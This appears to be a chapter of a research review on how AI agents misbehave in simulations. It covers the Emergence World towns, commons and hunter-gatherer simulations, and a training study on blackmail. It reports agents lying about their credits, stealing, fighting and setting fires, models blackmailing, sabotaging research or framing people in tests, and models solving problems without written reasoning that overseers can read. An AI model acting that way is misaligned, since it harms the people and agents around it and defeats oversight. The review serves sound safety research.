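*Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that research needs more evidence from real incidents, because many tests are unrealistic and start without a hypothesis. Incidents can show that something happens, but they seldom show what the same agent would have done in another situation. To find out, researchers could randomly assign shortages to the vending-machine businesses. Some agents would lose a tenth of their deliveries, some half and some none. The model, goal and prompt wording would be the same for all of them. The prompts would not mention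 survival, and every agent would have an honest option, such as paying more to another supplier or asking a human for help.

Such an experiment would need many more runs than most of these studies had. A model that does no harm in 20 runs could still do harm about 16% of the time. To reliably detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of dishonest emails, researchers would need about 700 emails in each condition, and more if emails from the same run tend to be alike. They should also fix the scenario before seeing how any model responds to it, unlike Lynch and colleagues, who searched for scenarios in which particular models misbehaved. They could also present the same facts with and without dramatic details, to test Boudry's suggestion that models are continuing a story.

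## How different models behave in the same situation

In the power-grid simulation, some models almost never tapped the grid and others did so constantly, which gives reason to doubt that competition and scarcity produce the same conduct in any agent. But those runs lasted only 13 turns. Waltz expects states under the same pressures to become alike over time, and the same could happen to models that share an environment for weeks.

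### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town and ran five copies of it for 15 days each, with ten agents per copy. Four of the towns each used a single model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Every town had the same rules, tools and starting resources, and the same ten characters, with roles such as explorer, risk researcher and conflict mediator.

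Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by presenting recent achievements to the other agents, who voted on which of them should get a grant. An agent could also ask a neighbour for credits or steal them, and it could punch others or set buildings on fire. In the prompt, the researchers called violence criminal and theft illegal, but they also listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to gain "influence", one of four needs the agents had to maintain. No police force or court punished crimes, though residents could pass laws or vote to remove an agent.

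| Town | Agents alive at the end | Violence, theft and arson | Verified lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The crime figures are less exact than they look. Akkil and colleagues show town totals only in a graph, so the numbers for the four single-model towns come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's announcement of the study. The announcement gives a total of 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's counts for each agent add up to 237. The paper also gives two figures, 28 and 56, for the number of fires one agent in that town set.

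Even so, the differences between towns are far too large to be counting errors. The towns' crime figures had diverged within the first week, and being under the same pressures did not make the towns more alike. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora back. Five agents had committed crimes by the end of the first day. In the Claude town, the agents spent their first day passing twelve measures, including a tax on inaction. They went on to cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which Akkil and colleagues regard as closer to rubber-stamping than to debate.

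The Grok town lasted about four days and had 183 crimes, or about 46 a day. The Gemini town had the same daily rate, yet all ten of its agents survived. Crime could not kill anyone directly, because agents died only when they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. GPT-5-mini's agents committed two crimes, but they also cast no votes and failed to do what they needed to survive. According to Emergence AI, they were all dead within seven days. Their low crime count may reflect how little they did rather than restraint.

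The prompt told agents that their ultimate goal was to live and thrive. Yet Emergence AI describes an agent, Mira, that cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". One anecdote is weak evidence, and the model may have been writing a dramatic end for its character. But anyone who treats an agent's fight for energy as evidence of a survival instinct should also treat cases like this one as evidence against such an instinct.

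### A town with no violence and the most lies

The Claude town had no violence, theft or arson, but it had more verified lies than any other town. In nearly all of them, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the town's ledger showed that it still had credits.

Akkil and colleagues found these lies by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every logged action and then checking what it flagged against the town's records. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town. Some of the others were true accusations of theft or arson. They set aside another 11 flags in the Claude town because the agents had openly said they were spreading false claims as an experiment on one another.

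The count of 18 lies exaggerates how often Claude agents decided to lie. An agent that sent the same false plea to five neighbours added five to the total, and all 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The towns also ran for different lengths of time, and four lies in the Grok town's four days is nearly the same daily rate as 18 in the Claude town's 15 days. The method also misses any lie that can't be disproved from the records. In the Gemini town, eight of the 16 flags concerned claims that nobody could check, and the model doing the flagging came from the same family as the agents.

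The lies were about credits, the one thing every agent needed to stay alive. A false plea for help is worth making only if neighbours might respond, so a peaceful town may give agents more chances to lie this way than a violent one. The study did not test this explanation.

### Four models in one town

Comparing the single-model towns is an imperfect version of the first of the two tests, which changes the agent and keeps the situation, because an agent's neighbours are part of its situation. When the researchers replaced Claude with Grok, each agent got a different model and nine different neighbours. If one model is slightly more likely to throw a punch, and every punch provokes another, that small difference in disposition could produce a large difference between towns.

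The mixed town avoids much of this problem because agents from all four models lived there together. It also allows the second test, because each model can be observed both among copies of itself and among other models. The table shows violations as a percentage of all the actions each model's agents took.

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
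| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The models still differed when they shared a town. Gemini agents broke the rules about a hundred times as often as Claude agents, so different neighbours cannot explain the whole gap between the single-model towns. Neighbours do seem to have mattered for Grok, whose rate fell by about 90% in the mixed town. The effect of neighbours therefore depends on the model. Grok and Gemini had similar crime rates in their single-model towns, but in the mixed town Gemini's rate was about ten times Grok's, a difference that testing each model only among its own kind would have missed.

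Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to the influence of a "low-violation majority" around it, but elsewhere they write that the Claude agents in the same town faced a "high-violation majority". The first description fits their figures better, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations.

The rise in Claude's rate comes from three acts by one agent, Kade, out of 8,168 actions by the mixed town's two Claude agents. On the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the public library, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town, but that difference could easily be luck. At its mixed-town rate, Kade would commit about 1.3 violations in that many actions, and none about a quarter of the time. The order of events is better evidence that the situation mattered,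 since Kade's violations all came after the arson and targeted only the agent responsible.

Retaliation is a simpler explanation of Kade's conduct than Emergence AI's broader conclusion that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. If Kade had picked up the habit of stealing, it would probably have robbed other neighbours as well, and the town's other Claude agent, Lovely, never broke the rules.

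### What the roles asked for

A difference in roles could also explain the change in Grok's rate, because the Grok agents in the mixed town did not have all the roles that Grok agents had in their own town. The three Grok agents in the mixed town were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The conflict mediator, Anchor, ran on Gemini. Despite the title, Anchor's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict" and to create real stakes through methods that included physical confrontations. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) re-implemented the town with only Grok agents and found that most of the crimes came from a single agent whose role description called for conflict.

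Leaving out a single agent could produce the whole fall in the Grok agents' rate of violations, even if no agent's behaviour had changed. Suppose ten equally active agents break the rules in 4.6% of their actions on average, and one of them commits nine tenths of the violations. The other nine then average about 0.5%, which is roughly the rate for Grok agents in the mixed town.

In the original Grok town, however, the violations were probably less concentrated. Kade, the risk researcher, ran on Grok there and broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions, not far below the town's average. In the mixed town, where the same role ran on Claude, the rate was 0.07%. A role that involves conflict does not always lead to crime either. Anchor ran on Gemini in the mixed town and broke the rules in only 0.6% of its actions, while Flora, a "resource strategist" on the same model, did so in 7.8%. The researchers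 could separate the effects of roles and neighbours by running the mixed town many times and randomly assigning the models to the ten characters each time.

The study has other limits. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the general pattern was the same, but they report numbers from only one run of each. To save money, they used cheaper models rather than each company's best. They also told every agent which model it was running on, so the prompts differed by a line as well as the models. Finally, no one enforced the towns' rules, as in New York when diplomats could ignore parking fines, so the study cannot show whether enforcement would narrow the gaps between models as it did between diplomats.

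### Motives set by a prompt

Models from different companies differ in many ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show why they behave differently. Researchers can change one thing at a time by giving the same model different motives in the prompt.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied groups of agents that shared a lake. Some agents began with a selfish norm, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and others with an altruistic one, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". In each round the agents decided how hard to fish, could punish one another at a loss to themselves, and voted on a rule for the whole group. Nobody told them how their catch would affect the stock. A run ended when the fish were nearly gone, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

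Fish grew back three times as fast in the rich version as in the harsh one. If the lake can hold 100 fish and the agents leave 50, five new fish appear before the next round in the harsh version and 15 in the rich one. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs for each combination of model, environment and mix of starting norms. The table shows how much of the variation in the groups' survival time was associated with each factor.

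| Source of variation | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 6% | 28% |
| Starting norms | 2% | 2% |
| Interaction of the two | 11% | 4% |
| Differences between runs of the same kind | 81% | 65% |

The choice of model mattered more than the starting norms in both lakes, though in the harsh lake the interaction between model and norms mattered more than either alone. There, starting with altruistic norms helped larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 last longer. Smaller models ruined the lake early whatever norm they began with, because they could not work out how much fishing it would bear. In the rich lake, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught so little that an agent starved even though fish were plentiful, and selfish groups of the same models often did better.

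The largest share of the variation, shown in the last row, is between runs that had the same model, norms and lake. One run of a simulated society therefore predicts the next poorly, which is a reason for caution about the numbers reported from the five towns.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the institutions, using three of the models. Groups that neither voted on a common rule nor saw how well other members were doing lasted about 16 rounds on average. Groups that voted but did not see how others were doing lasted 27, and the initially selfish groups among them lasted 38. A selfish starting norm was evidently no obstacle when the agents could agree on a rule. But the study measured how long a group and its fish lasted, not violence or theft, and a group can fail through bad judgement without anyone meaning to exploit the others.

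*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt together, share food, have children, rob and fight. Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. Universal agents or their descendants were alive at the end of 12 of the 20 runs, compared with 10 for reciprocal agents, 8 for kin-focused agents and 4 for selfish agents.

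Zhou and colleagues conclude that evolution strongly disfavours selfishness, but part of that result follows from how they defined the types of agent. Children were born weak and usually needed food from a parent to survive, and the researchers told selfish agents to have children but not to look after them. So a selfish agent could rob its neighbours successfully all its life and still leave no descendants.

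When food was short, there were a few killings. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that a neighbour who would never help or share was a deadly competitor. Kin-focused agents also attacked selfish ones pre-emptively. This is the distrust Hobbes described, and it depended on both the shortage and the agents' motives, because universal agents in the same shortage did not see others as threats of that kind and avoided such attacks. With only four runs in that setting and no count of the killings, we can't tell how often to expect them.

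The main runs of that simulation used GPT-5-mini, the model whose agents committed only two crimes in their town. A few sentences about what to care about and a shortage of food were enough for some of its agents to kill, so the town's low crime rate was not a fixed property of the model. Zhou and colleagues accept that individual agents were following instructions. The killings therefore show what the model will do in a role someone gives it, not what it would do without one.

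### Changing the agent by training

Training can change an agent more lastingly than a prompt can. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. The original model was one of those that had resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 tests. They then put every copy through the same three scenarios, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Because the scenarios and the original model stayed the same, this is a much cleaner version of the first test than a comparison between different companies' models.

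| Training material | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| A larger set of cases with explanations | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone helped only a little, but adding the reasons for that conduct made a large difference. In the most efficient training material, a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This material did not resemble the tests, and it needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of test-like cases. Its effect depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step,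 misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

Changing the agent while keeping the situation fixed removed nearly all of the harm. The threats and temptations in the tests never caused every agent to misbehave. The model had no biological drives, so the change could not have worked by removing one.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came mainly from imitation. Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with little practice in using tools. They suggest that when the model met an unfamiliar dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how an AI in such a story behaves. In one test, the model was more likely to sabotage research if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable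 AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. These results support Bengio's and Boudry's view that models take their conduct from human texts, but they do not rule out that the models also had an instrumental motive.

Good behaviour on the tests did not always carry over to other situations. The copies trained on test-like cases did no better on a separate, broader audit, while the copy trained on giving advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained partly on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like cases. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful conduct in scenarios their tests do not cover.

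Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at the same company, Anthropic, gives a more general warning in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment shows that some training carries over further, but developers cannot assume that it will. It is also becoming harder to check whether it has. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may no longer be able to tell from the written reasoning whether a model behaved well because of its values or because it recognised the kind of case it had been trained on.
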